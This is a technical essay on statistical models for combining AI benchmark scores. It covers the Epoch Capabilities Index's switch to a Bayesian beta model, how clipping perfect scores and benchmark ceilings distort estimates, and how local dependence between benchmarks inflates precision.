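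Prediction is less demanding than interpreting the factors, because rotating them doesn't change the expected scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos use a method that closely resembles a two-factor GLLVM, with the same kind of linear predictor on the logit scale but least squares in place of a beta likelihood. They predicted the scores of 27 AI models, each from a table that predated the model's release plus five of its own results. The median error was 4.83 points out of 100. A few factors estimated from a mostly empty table evidently help predict unseen scores, even where the data can't determine what the separate factors mean.

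Nothing like the plant study has yet tested whether they also recover capability itself. A suitable simulation would use about 38 columns, positive loadings, ceilings around 0.95 and the pattern of empty cells from a real score table. The hurdle model would probably lose its advantage in that simulation, because zeros and ones would be too rare to support its extra equations and would add little information beyond the other scores.

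## The Epoch Capabilities Index as a one-factor beta model

In November 2026 Epoch AI turned its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) into a one-factor beta model. The earlier version fitted the same logistic curve by least squares, so the main change is in how the model treats noise. This affects how uncertain the estimates are and how much weight a perfect score gets.

### The least-squares version of 2025

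Ho and colleagues wanted the simplest statistical model that might work, because few people had tried to combine benchmarks in this way. They estimate the capabilities, difficulties and slopes by minimising the sum of squared differences between actual and expected scores. With 179 AI models and 38 benchmarks, there are 253 free parameters after fixing two to set the zero point and the unit. They estimate these parameters from 1,324 scores.

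With so little data per parameter, some estimates would grow without limit. For example, if every AI model scored 0 on a benchmark, raising its estimated difficulty would always improve the fit slightly. Ho and colleagues therefore added L2 regularization, a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared parameters, with a strength of 0.1. The penalty keeps such estimates finite but can't make them accurate. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few AI models score well on them and most results lie on the flat lower part of the curve.

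Epoch AI ran some of the benchmarks itself with a consistent setup and collected the other scores from outside sources, whose setups vary. Developers may publish only their best results. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, its own runs and independent leaderboards guard against this because both report results whether or not they are favorable. According to the discussion under Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the table of scores includes old, saturated benchmarks such as WinoGrande, which extend the scale back to earlier AI models, and covers small AI models less well because Epoch AI prioritizes the frontier.

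A single capability score per AI model fits some benchmarks better than others. Ho and colleagues report an average R², the share of the variance in scores that the curve explains, of 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. The curve was fitted to these same scores, so the figures probably overstate how well it would predict new ones. On SWE-Bench Verified, a coding benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than expected and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than expected and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues read this as weak evidence that the two developers optimise for different things, a difference that a single factor cannot represent.

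The error bars in this version had no probability attached to them. Ho and colleagues moved one capability away from its best value until the loss had risen by 5%, and drew the bar to that point. If the noise were independent and equally large everywhere, and the penalty were ignored, the bar would extend about seven standard errors from the best value, compared with about two for a 95% confidence interval.

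The threshold also depends on the whole table. Doubling the table with scores of similar quality would double the total loss and widen the bar for an AI model with no new scores by about 40%. The bars therefore show which estimates are relatively uncertain, but they can't give the probability that one AI model is more capable than another.

### The Bayesian version of 2026

That probability was one reason for the change to a Bayesian model. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Barry (2026) promises better-justified uncertainty estimates and direct comparisons between AI models. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists the note under 4 November 2026, with Emilia Álvarez as co-author. Before then, Barry had built a Bayesian version, and *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* had extended it to four factors.

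In the new version, as Epoch AI defines it, each score follows a beta distribution around the logistic curve:

score ~ Beta(μφ, (1 − μ)φ), with φ = 1/(4σ_b²) − 1.

Here μ is the expected score, and σ_b is the standard deviation of scores on benchmark b when the expected score is 0.5. In general the standard deviation is 2σ_b√(μ(1 − μ)), so it shrinks towards either end of the scale. This is equivalent to the usual beta variance, with σ_b in place of the precision φ, and a σ_b of 0.1 corresponds to a φ of 24. Each benchmark has its own σ_b, so scores on noisier benchmarks count for less. If slope and expected score are the same, a score on a benchmark with a σ_b of 0.05 (φ = 99) counts about four times as much as a score on one with a σ_b of 0.1.

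A Bayesian fit also needs a prior for every parameter, meaning a distribution that describes what values are plausible before the scores come in. Epoch AI chose these:

| Parameter | Prior | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Capability C | uniform from −50 to 50 | none |
| Difficulty D | uniform from −50 to 50 | all D sum to 0 |
| Slope α | log-normal, median 1, log spread τ_α | all α multiply to 1 |
| Noise σ_b | log-normal, median σ_median, log spread τ_σ | between 0 and 0.5 |
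| τ_α | log-normal, median 0.5, log spread 0.5 | none |
| σ_median | log-normal, median 0.1, log spread 0.5 | none |
| τ_σ | log-normal, median 0.5, log spread 0.5 | none |

The log spread is the standard deviation of the parameter's logarithm. The last three rows make the priors on slope and noise hierarchical, so the fit uses all the benchmarks together to estimate a typical σ_b and how much slopes and noise vary. The fewer scores a benchmark has, the more the prior pulls its slope and noise toward typical values. The prior still allows benchmarks to differ widely. With every quantity in the last three rows at its median, 90% of benchmarks would have slopes between 0.44 and 2.3 and noise between 0.044 and 0.23 before the constraints apply. That range of noise corresponds to precisions from about 128 down to 4.

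Epoch AI deliberately chose priors on capability and difficulty that have little effect on the estimates. If the slopes of WeirdML and ARC-AGI (0.08 and 0.21 on the published ECI scale) are typical, one raw unit is about 8 ECI points, and the uniform prior allows values hundreds of points away in either direction. Epoch AI avoids the usual GLLVM's pull towards the average and also leaves out release date, developer and computing power. These choices are sensible for an index meant to detect exceptional AI models, but they widen the interval for any AI model with little data.

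The prior on noise is more important because it makes near-zero noise improbable, which guards against the runaway precision that probably made Zhu's beta fit fail. Sampling also helps, because a sampler visits regions in proportion to the probability they hold rather than searching for the highest point, and a very tall, narrow spike may hold little probability.

Epoch AI clips all scores to the range from 0.001 to 0.999 and includes an AI model only if at least four of its normalized scores lie between 0.1 and 0.9. Epoch AI then uses all of that model's scores, including perfect ones. The 2025 version required only results on four benchmarks, whatever the scores. An AI model could therefore enter with four scores above 0.95, and its estimate would have depended almost entirely on the shape of the curve near the ceiling, where that shape is least certain.

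Under the stricter rule, Epoch AI must keep adding harder benchmarks to include strong new AI models, because these models have fewer scores below 0.9 as benchmarks saturate. The index has 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

Epoch AI fits the model with the No-U-Turn Sampler in the Python package PyMC. It runs four chains from separate starting points, and after the pilot run each chain takes 500 tuning steps and then 1,000 draws. Epoch AI accepts the result only if it passes three checks. First, no draw may end in a divergence, which signals that the sampler has failed to track a sharply curved region accurately. Second, the statistic R̂, which compares the variation between chains with the variation within them, may not exceed 1.01. Third, for every parameter, the correlated draws must provide as much information as at least 400 independent ones. If a fit fails, Epoch AI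 repeats it with up to 16,000 draws per chain and, as a last resort, returns to the sampler's default settings with up to 32,000.

These standards are strict enough for the published averages. But the requirement of 400 draws applies to the middle of each distribution, not specifically to its tails, where the ends of a credible interval lie. If the tails are sampled equally well, each end of a 90% interval has a random error of about a tenth of a standard deviation.

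### Anchors and intervals

Epoch AI converts each draw to a scale on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet sits at 130 and GPT-5 at 150:

ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C_Sonnet) / (C_GPT-5 − C_Sonnet).

The published ECI is the average over all draws, and its 90% credible interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The two anchors have no interval because every draw assigns them the same values. Their capabilities are still uncertain, but that uncertainty is included in the intervals of the other AI models, which describe positions relative to the anchors.

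The effect grows with an AI model's distance from GPT-5. If the true raw gap between the anchors were 5% larger than estimated, an AI model 24 points above GPT-5 would drop by about 1.1 points, even if its raw lead over GPT-5 stayed the same, whereas one only a point above GPT-5 would hardly move.

The same conversion gives a check on how stable the index has been. In the 2025 paper, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a capability of 1.81 and GPT-5 one of 2.65, so one unit there is worth about 24 ECI points. The last column below comes from Epoch AI's analysis of the frontier trend, which uses data from 1 September 2026, before the switch to the Bayesian version:

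| AI model | Capability, 2025 paper | Converted to ECI | ECI, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 1.40 | 120.2 | 119.5 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 125.0 | 126.2 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 136.7 | 137.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.26 | 140.7 | 143.0 |
| o3 | 2.51 | 146.7 | 147.1 |

Of the 15 AI models that Ho and colleagues list besides the two anchors, Claude Opus 4 has the largest discrepancy, at 2.3 points. Ten months of new AI models and results barely changed the old estimates. This suggests that the method is stable, but it is not an independent test, since much of the data and the curve itself stayed the same.

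The September data also include 90% intervals. Epoch AI obtained them with the bootstrap, which refits the index to many resampled versions of the data, 500 in this case, and records how much the estimates vary:

| AI model | ECI | 90% interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 96.0 | 85.6–103.4 | 17.8 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 | 9.3 |
| Qwen3-Max | 143.8 | 140.5–157.8 | 17.3 |
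| GPT-5.1 | 149.6 | 148.6–150.8 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | 158.7–164.4 | 5.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 | 6.4 |

GPT-5.1 has a narrow interval partly because it is close to an anchor, and LLaMA-7B has a wide one partly because it is far from both anchors. Qwen3-Max's interval extends 14 points up but only 3 points down. A single low score may be holding its estimate down, in which case resampled tables without that score would produce a much higher value. A bootstrap is awkward for an AI model with only a few scores, because leaving one out can change the estimate drastically. A Bayesian fit avoids these jumps because it uses all the scores in every draw.

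The top four AI models in the September table were within 1.5 points of each other, each with an interval about six points wide. The data may still be enough to rank them, even though the intervals overlap. Two AI models tested on the same benchmarks share the errors in those benchmarks' estimated difficulties and in the gap between the anchors, and much of this shared error cancels in a direct comparison.

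The Bayesian version makes that comparison easy, because one can count the draws in which the first AI model has the higher capability. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, that GPT-6 Astra has a 72% probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. If the difference in capability is roughly normally distributed, these probabilities correspond to leads of about 0.6 and 2.3 standard deviations. The choice of anchors does not affect either probability, because converting to the ECI scale preserves the order of AI models within each draw, provided that GPT-5 comes out ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both probabilities assume that the one-factor beta model is right.

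The estimates themselves changed little. For AI models stronger than GPT-4, Bogaart and colleagues put the average change at about one ECI point, and they found no notable change for any frontier AI model. This average is small compared with the September intervals but about as large as the gaps between adjacent AI models at the top of the ranking, so closely ranked models could still have swapped positions.

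### Sensitivity to perfect scores

On 17 November 2026, two weeks after the switch, Tim H (2026) reported in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the new version of the index depends on the value that replaces a perfect score. The old version did not have this weakness, because least squares can fit a score of exactly 1 without replacing it. The arithmetic of clipping predicts this dependence on ε, the amount by which a perfect score is lowered.

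How far could this move an AI model on the ECI scale? An invented example gives an idea. Suppose an AI model only just meets the inclusion rule, with four scores of 0.5 on benchmarks of difficulty 155. On those scores alone, its ECI is 155. It also has a perfect score on an easier benchmark with ARC-AGI's difficulty of 145.4, where an AI model at 155 would expect to score 0.88. All five benchmarks have ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21 and a precision of 24, and the calculation treats these values as known. The best-fitting ECI is then:

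| Treatment of the perfect score | ECI |
|---|---|
| Least squares, no clipping | 155.2 |
| Beta, clipped to 0.99 | 155.9 |
| Beta, clipped to 0.999 | 156.6 |
| Beta, clipped to 0.9999 | 157.2 |

The perfect score adds 0.2 points under least squares and 1.6 under Epoch AI's rule. Each tenfold change in ε shifts the result by another 0.6 or 0.7 points. For comparison, the four middling scores alone would give a standard error of about 0.95. The choice of ε is therefore a noticeable but not overwhelming source of error when one score in five is perfect, and several perfect scores would make this error larger.

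The jump from 0.2 to 1.6 comes from how the two methods treat noise. Under least squares, a score of 1 when the expected score is 0.88 is an unremarkable residual of 0.12, while under the beta distribution it is stronger evidence of higher capability. In principle that is an improvement, but the strength of the evidence depends on ε.

In the real index, the fit also re-estimates the difficulty, slope and noise of every benchmark, which may soften the effect. If perfect scores on a benchmark look more extreme, the fit can raise σ_b and give all scores on that benchmark less weight. The effect can also spread through the anchors. If GPT-5 has a perfect score somewhere, a smaller ε raises its raw capability. Because GPT-5 is fixed at 150, each index point then covers a larger difference in raw capability, and AI models above 130 that have no perfect scores move down. The most exposed AI models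 are those with several perfect scores and few results in the middle of the scale. This is a problem because they are likely to be recent and strong, and people mostly consult the index about frontier models.

Epoch AI's publication list shows no further change to the method up to 3 December 2026. The requirement of four scores between 0.1 and 0.9 reduces the dependence on ε, since no AI model's position can depend on perfect scores alone, but doesn't remove it. Epoch AI knows how many questions there are in the benchmarks it runs itself, so it could use a beta-binomial likelihood for those and an ordered beta likelihood for the others. A simpler precaution would be to publish the index under two or three values of ε, so that readers could see which positions depend on the choice.

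### The latest values

On 11 November 2026, Bogaart and colleagues reported point values of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic had released two days earlier, and 169 for GPT-6 Astra, the previous record holder. Both values come from the Bayesian version, so the widths of the September intervals, which come from the older version, don't apply to them. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the two models named in the title held the top places in the index by 17 November. Neither met the standard Epoch AI sets for its own employees when Hong tested them on real tasks from its work. An ECI of 174 shows a model's position relative to other AI models, and no value on the scale marks the level of a competent employee.

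ECI values from different dates should be compared with care. Lee gives Astra an ECI of 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, written when Astra still led the index, with Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. Astra's rise from 166 to 169 is larger than the average change from the new method. New results may account for part of the rise, because Epoch AI fits all the data jointly, so an AI model's value can shift even when its own scores stay the same.

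Mixing versions matters most for claims about trends. Epoch AI fitted a line to the September values of the AI models that led the index when they were released, starting with the first reasoning models in September 2024. The line rises by 14 points a year. Extended to the week of Fable 5.2's release, it gives about 168, with a 90% prediction interval from 164 to 174. Fable 5.2's score of 174 is at the top of that interval. But the trend is based on the old version and the score comes from the new one, so a one-point difference between versions would determine whether the release counts as a surprise. Refitting the trend to Bayesian values for all the earlier leaders would resolve the question.

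The ECI is easy to confuse with Anthropic's index, the AECI, and with the values Epoch AI publishes for single domains such as mathematics and software engineering. Fable 5.2 stands at 179.4 on the AECI, according to *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (Lifland, 2026). For the domain values, Epoch AI keeps the difficulties and slopes from the general fit and re-estimates only the capabilities, using the scores in that domain (Epoch AI, *Domain-specific ECI*). Astra's value for mathematics was 170 when its general ECI was 166, so it did as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected of an AI model with a general ECI of 170.

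## What a saturated score still tells us

A perfect score sets a lower limit on an AI model's capability but no upper limit. Suppose an AI model answers all 25 questions correctly on a benchmark with a slope of 1, and its answers are independent. It would do this less than 5% of the time if its expected score were below 0.887, so its capability is probably at least 2.1 units above the benchmark's difficulty. With 500 questions, the limit rises to 5.1 units. Either result does little to distinguish an AI model 8 units above the difficulty from one 80 units above it. Scores just short of perfect are harder to interpret because their value as evidence depends on the distribution the analyst assumes and on whether the benchmark's real ceiling is 1.

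### Information near the ceiling

Fisher information measures that evidence. It is the variance of the rate at which the log-likelihood changes with capability, and one divided by its square root approximates the standard error of the capability estimate. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cautions that raw information values are hard to interpret when the ability scale has no physical unit, but values on the same scale can be compared.

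For k right answers to n independent questions, with a slope of 1, the log-likelihood changes at the rate k − nμ. The variance of that rate is

I = nμ(1−μ),

which peaks at μ = 0.5 and vanishes at both ends. With a slope of α, the result is α² times as large.

For a beta-distributed score y, the log-density changes with μ at the rate φ[logit y − E(logit y)]. The variance of logit y is ψ′(μφ) + ψ′((1−μ)φ), where ψ′ is the trigamma function, the second derivative of log Γ. Since μ rises with capability at the rate μ(1−μ), the information about capability is

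I = φ²[ψ′(μφ) + ψ′((1−μ)φ)] × [μ(1−μ)]².

When x is small, ψ′(x) is close to 1/x². As μ approaches 1, the second trigamma term therefore grows like 1/((1−μ)φ)². This cancels φ² and (1−μ)² and leaves μ², so the information tends to 1 instead of 0.

The table compares the two formulas and adds an ordered beta model. The ordered beta model's upper cutpoint gives an AI model with μ = 0.9 a 7% chance of a perfect score, the same chance it would have on a 25-question test.

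| μ | Beta, φ = 24 | Ordered beta, φ = 24 | Binomial, 25 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.26 | 6.21 | 6.25 |
| 0.9 | 2.62 | 2.50 | 2.25 |
| 0.95 | 1.71 | 1.59 | 1.19 |
| 0.99 | 1.05 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 0.999 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

At μ = 0.99, the standard error is about 1 under the beta model and 2 under the binomial. At μ = 0.999, it is still about 1 under the beta model but rises to 6.3 under the binomial.

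The surplus comes from decimal places that a short test cannot produce. With φ = 24 and μ = 0.99, the beta distribution places about 44% of scores above 0.999, and the difference between 0.999 and 0.9999 counts as evidence. A 25-question test has no possible score between 0.96 and 1. Clipping gives every perfect score the same value, so it doesn't supply the missing detail.

The two formulas agree much better when an AI model is expected to get several questions wrong. At μ = 0.99, a beta model with φ = 499 gives an information of 5.5, and 500 independent questions give 5.0. The problem is therefore worst on short benchmarks, but it also occurs when precision varies. In Noel and Dauvier's model, as given in *β³-IRT*, the information falls from 0.82 at the midpoint to 0.25 and then stays there.

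Counts behave differently because they have a finite number of outcomes, and near the ceiling one outcome becomes almost certain, so the information in a count fades. *Sequential Design for Computerized Adaptive Testing that Allows for Response Revision* (2015) gives the same result for a model of multiple-choice answers, in which information goes to 0 at both extremes of ability. The ordered beta model's information also fades, because the model gives a perfect score its own probability, though the table shows it fading more slowly than the binomial's. This is a good reason to prefer a count or ordered beta model for saturated benchmarks, in addition to the trouble with scores of exactly 1.

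### Floors and ceilings

All of this assumes that expected scores run from 0 to 1. The four-parameter logistic curve drops that assumption:

expected score = c + (d − c) σ(α(C − D)).

The floor c is the score expected from guessing, the ceiling d is the score an arbitrarily strong AI model would get, and the difficulty D is now the capability at which the expected score is halfway between them. Setting d to 1 gives the three-parameter curve. Psychometricians use both curves for single questions, but *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies the three-parameter curve to average scores, with some simplifying assumptions. If the questions differ much in difficulty, the average of their curves rises more gradually than any one of them.

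Guessing adds noise at the low end of the scale, where weak AI models score. For an AI model a tenth of the way from floor to ceiling on a 25-question test with a slope of 1, the information in the score is 2.25 if the floor is zero. It drops to 0.52 if each question has four options and guessing raises the floor to 0.25.

Rescaling the scores so that 0.25 becomes 0 doesn't solve this, because the noise from guessing remains. On 100 four-option questions, an AI model with an expected score of 0.265 has a rescaled expected score of 0.02, and its rescaled scores have a standard deviation of 0.059. A beta distribution with the same mean and φ = 99 would have a standard deviation of 0.014, so the fit would give such scores far too much weight.

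Scores can also fall below the guessing rate. Epoch AI reports that Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% over 16 runs on GPQA Diamond, a four-option science test, and that open-mistral-7b scored 13%. Both often failed to answer in the required format. A statistical model with a floor fixed at the guessing rate has to treat the shortfall as noise, although it recurs from run to run.

Ceilings below 1 come mostly from faulty questions. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) fitted the four-parameter curve to individual questions from seven benchmarks, using answers from 114 AI models. Of 19,164 questions, 12,357 had an estimated ceiling above 0.999 and 151 had one below 0.001. A benchmark's ceiling is the average of its questions' ceilings, so if strong AI models always contradict the answer key on 7% of the questions and get the rest right, the benchmark's ceiling is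 0.93.

What happens if an analyst ignores a ceiling of 0.93? Take a benchmark with a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, and five AI models whose scores equal their expected values:

| True capability | Score | Capability read from the correct slope and difficulty, no ceiling | Capability read from a refitted curve, no ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.111 | −2.08 | −2.79 |
| 0 | 0.465 | −0.14 | 0.18 |
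| 2 | 0.819 | 1.51 | 2.71 |
| 4 | 0.913 | 2.35 | 4.00 |
| 6 | 0.928 | 2.55 | 4.31 |

The third column uses the correct slope and difficulty but omits the ceiling, which alone lowers the strongest AI model's estimated capability by 3.4 units. In practice, other benchmarks also provide evidence about the capabilities, so the fit will partly distort the curve instead. The last column uses the curve that a binomial fit without a ceiling would give this benchmark if the capabilities were known exactly, with a slope of 0.65 and a difficulty of 0.40. In both columns, the estimates for the top two AI models are at most 0.31 units apart, although the true gap is 2 units. The refitted curve also predicts a score of 0.97 for the strongest AI model, so its lower actual score looks like a weakness on this benchmark.

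Omitting the ceiling also makes the estimates look too certain. With φ = 24, a score of 0.92 on this benchmark gives a capability estimate with a standard error of 0.66 if the beta model has no ceiling, but 4.9 if the ceiling is included. The score then carries about one fifty-fifth of the information. When the ceiling is below 1, even a beta likelihood loses its information near the top, because the expected score stops rising with capability while the scatter persists. Epoch AI's formula for the ECI has no ceiling parameter, so the index is vulnerable to both errors on benchmarks with faulty questions.

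The parameter is easy to add but hard to estimate. A low ceiling may mean a wrong answer key, an ambiguous question or a question that is still too hard for every AI model tested. Land and Bikel found that the fit could also settle on the wrong solution. One mislabelled question got a ceiling of 0.73, although a ceiling of 0 explained the answers better. They therefore fitted each question twice, with the ceiling forced to 1 and then to 0, and compared the likelihoods. The fit with a ceiling of 0 had the higher likelihood on 874 questions. Of these, 81% were mislabelled or had no single best answer, according to GPT-5.4's assessment of several strong AI models' judgments, and 95% of the 200 most suspicious questions were mislabelled.

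We could use an audit of this kind to set a benchmark's ceiling without relying on the reported scores. This would be safer than estimating the ceiling from the few top scores, because a higher difficulty or a gentler slope might explain those scores almost as well as a lower ceiling.

### Benchmarks that nearly every AI model fails

At the other end of the scale, the difficulty of the benchmark is the main unknown. Suppose a new benchmark has 50 questions. An AI model with a known capability of 2 gets one right, and another with a capability of 3 gets two, three or four right. A logistic curve through both scores gives:

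| Right answers, second AI model | Slope | Difficulty | Capability implied by a later score of 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 7.5 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 1.14 | 5.4 | 4.7 |
| 4 | 1.45 | 4.7 | 4.1 |

One or two lucky answers move the estimated difficulty by almost three units. They also determine how impressive the first AI model to reach 0.30 will look.

The estimated difficulty is more likely to be too high than too low. A much lower difficulty would imply better scores than any model has achieved, so the data rule it out, but a much higher one would barely change the expected scores, which are already near 0. Ho and colleagues suspect that their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are too high, and they report much wider error bars for them. They compare the problem to forecasting an AI model's performance before it has reached the steep part of the curve.

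If every AI model scores 0 on a benchmark, a count model needs a prior to give a finite estimate of the benchmark's difficulty. A clipped beta model gives a finite estimate even without a prior, because clipping replaces the zeros with a small positive number. With φ = 24 and zeros stored as 0.001, the best-fitting expected score is about 0.012. The estimated difficulty therefore depends more on the choice of 0.001 than on the benchmark.

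Individual questions have the same problem. Hofmann and colleagues point out that questions no AI model in the calibration data answered correctly all get effectively the same maximum difficulty. A stronger AI model will soon be able to answer some of them, but the fitted statistical model doesn't distinguish the harder ones from the easier ones. The researchers recommend refitting regularly with new results. For the same reason, the estimated difficulty of a new benchmark should change, and probably fall, once several AI models score well on it.

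### Sensitivity curves and staggered difficulty

A sensitivity curve shows how the standard error of a capability estimate from one benchmark score varies with the AI model's capability. The error is smallest when the AI model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and it grows in both directions. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the ECI scale, but ARC-AGI is steeper. If each were as noisy as a 25-question test, the standard error for an AI model at 145.4 would be 1.9 ECI points from ARC-AGI and 5.0 from WeirdML. At 165, ARC-AGI would give the larger error, 7.6 points compared with 6.6 from WeirdML, and at 175 the errors would be 21 and 8.9.

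The height of the curve at its ends depends heavily on the noise assumed. For a score of 0.95 on ARC-AGI, the standard error is 10 points if the noise is the same size at every score, 4.4 if it is binomial, and 3.6 under the beta formula. All three agree at a score of 0.5. Scores scatter less near the ends, so constant noise overstates the error there, but the beta formula understates it for a short test.

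How much we can learn from a near-perfect score also depends on the shape of the expected-score curve, which the data hardly constrain. Ho and colleagues replaced the logistic curve with a straight line cut off at 0 and 1. The two fitted about equally well (R² of 0.868 for the cut-off line and 0.864 for the logistic curve) and did similarly well in cross-validation. But under the cut-off line, any AI model past the upper cut-off has an expected score of exactly 1, so we can't tell from its score how far past it is. The information a near-perfect score adds under the logistic curve therefore comes largely from the curve's assumed shape, which these data could not confirm.

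Epoch AI guards against noisy values for single domains by requiring scores between 5% and 95% on at least two of the domain's benchmarks. A binomial score at either limit still carries 19% of its peak information. The general index uses limits of 10% and 90%, where a score carries 36%.

Combining benchmarks of different difficulty is a better defence than any choice of distribution. If scores are independent given capability, their information adds up. *On the Assessment of Benchmark Suites for Algorithm Comparison* (2021) uses this to suggest choosing difficulties according to the range of ability one wants to measure well. The table gives the standard error from five 25-question benchmarks with known difficulties and slopes of 1:

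| True capability | All five at difficulty 4 | Difficulties 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 8 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 12 | 4.9 | 1.4 |

Using benchmarks with a wider range of difficulties lowers precision somewhat in the middle of the scale but raises it far more at the top. It also links AI models that no single benchmark could compare. Ho and colleagues note that GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0 on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 is substantially more capable, and that o1 and o3 would both score almost perfectly on WinoGrande. With enough benchmarks of intermediate difficulty, all four can be placed on one scale. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and 264 AI models in the current fit of the ECI, which suggests that the figure of 41 benchmarks on the ECI overview page is out of date.

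A benchmark with a saturated average may still contain some hard questions. Hofmann and colleagues took advantage of this with a test that repeatedly picks the most informative question for an AI model's current estimated ability. They applied it to OLMo2-7B, a small open language model, during the last 30% of its training. The model's accuracy on 500 random questions from HellaSwag, a commonsense benchmark, fluctuated around the same level, but its estimated ability from 500 questions chosen this way kept rising.

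Most of that gain came from choosing the questions. Across six AI models and six benchmarks, with 50 questions per benchmark, accuracy on random questions had a rank correlation of 0.62 with training progress. Scoring random questions with the two-parameter logistic model raised the correlation only to 0.69, while also choosing the questions raised it to 0.86. The method also avoids many faulty questions, because these tend to have low slopes. In samples of 100 questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test, it picked an average of 0.01 mislabelled questions, compared with 0.75 for random selection.

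Choosing questions by how informative they are relies on estimated difficulties, which may be wrong. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) found that a large share of questions appear to carry almost no information about the weakest and strongest AI models when the estimated difficulties are treated as exact. Averaging over the uncertainty in the difficulties largely removed this problem, because a question that looks too easy might be harder than estimated. The averaging helps in choosing the next question, but it adds no information to a test that really is too easy.

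No response distribution can rank AI models that have reached the ceiling of every test they took. Suppose two such AI models have capabilities of 12 and 15, and both have an expected score equal to the ceiling on each benchmark. If their scores also vary by the same amount, the data have the same distribution for both, and any difference between their scores is due to chance. A beta model might still rank one above the other because it scored 0.931 instead of 0.928. An ordinal model would probably rank them equally, and a prior on release dates would place the newer one higher, but none of these results would be evidence about which AI model is more capable.

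Adding more easy benchmarks is an inefficient way to make a capability estimate more precise. If all benchmarks have a slope of 1 and the same length, it takes 14 that are 4 units too easy to provide as much information as one at the right difficulty, and about 100 that are 6 units too easy. Anthropic ran into this problem with its own version of the index, which covers about 300 AI models and hundreds of benchmarks. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of Anthropic's results, most of those benchmarks were below the level of Claude Mythos Preview, which made its score more uncertain.

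## Benchmarks and AI models that are not independent

All the standard errors so far assume that scores are independent given the factor. Real scores often have correlations that the factor doesn't explain, called local dependence. Local dependence makes capability estimates look more precise than they are, and it can change what the factor measures.

### Where leftover correlation comes from

Some benchmarks share material. MMLU-Pro is a harder extension of MMLU, so an AI model that saw MMLU questions during training may gain on both. Others share a subject, such as mathematics in GSM8K and MATH. Others share only an answer format, and an AI model that often breaks it will lose marks on all of them, whatever they test.

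Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, show how an omitted trait produces the correlation. Suppose AI models differ in some trait z, such as adherence to answer formats, that the statistical model leaves out. If z shifts the linear predictor of one benchmark by b₁z and that of another by b₂z, the leftover covariance between them is

b₁ × b₂ × Var(z).

The covariance is negative when the trait helps on one benchmark and hurts on the other. Instruction tuning, which trains an AI model to follow users' directions, may be such a trait. Hardy and colleagues studied AI models that use a chat template, the fixed conversation format that usually comes with instruction tuning. After adjusting for general capability, they found that these models did better on IFEval, an instruction-following test, and worse on MuSR, a test of reasoning about short narratives.

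Missing answers are a less obvious source of dependence. *A Doubly Latent Space Joint Model for Local Item and Person Dependence* (2016) gives the example of a timed test, where someone who fails to reach one question also fails to reach the later ones. A limit on time or output length could have the same effect on an AI model working through a long task.

The AI models can also depend on each other. Many entries on public leaderboards are fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of a few base models. These related models usually have similar capabilities, but the factor can represent that similarity, so it is not local dependence. Local dependence arises when related models deviate from the curve in the same way. For example, if a base model's training data contained many problems in the style of GSM8K, all the models derived from it may score higher than expected on GSM8K.

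### Counting the same evidence twice

In the example worked by hand earlier, an AI model scored 0.95, 0.70 and 0.20 on benchmarks with difficulties of 0, 2 and 4, slopes of 1 and a precision of 24. Its estimated capability was 2.77, with a standard error of 0.31. Now suppose that the middle benchmark appears in the table twice under different names. The sum of the weights μ(1−μ) rises from 0.4175 to 0.6275, and the formula gives

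1/√(25 × 0.6275) = 0.25.

The reported standard error falls by almost a fifth, although the data include no new test results. The estimate is now slightly worse because it gives one score too much weight. Its true standard error is 0.33, so a nominal 95% interval would contain the true capability only about 87% of the time.

Exact duplicates are rare, but partial ones behave similarly. If the table contained two different benchmarks of difficulty 2 with a leftover correlation of 0.5, the correct standard error would be 0.29. More generally, n equally informative benchmarks whose leftover correlation is ρ for every pair are worth only

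n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.3, ten benchmarks are worth 2.7, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 3.3.

### How a crowded subject pulls the factor

A subject with many benchmarks also moves the shared factor towards that subject. This is a worse problem than overconfidence, which wider intervals could correct.

Suppose ten benchmarks each have a loading of 0.71 on general capability. Seven of them are mathematics benchmarks, which also have a loading of 0.55 on a separate factor for mathematical strength. On the logit scale, which keeps the arithmetic linear, two mathematics benchmarks correlate at 0.8 and every other pair at 0.5.

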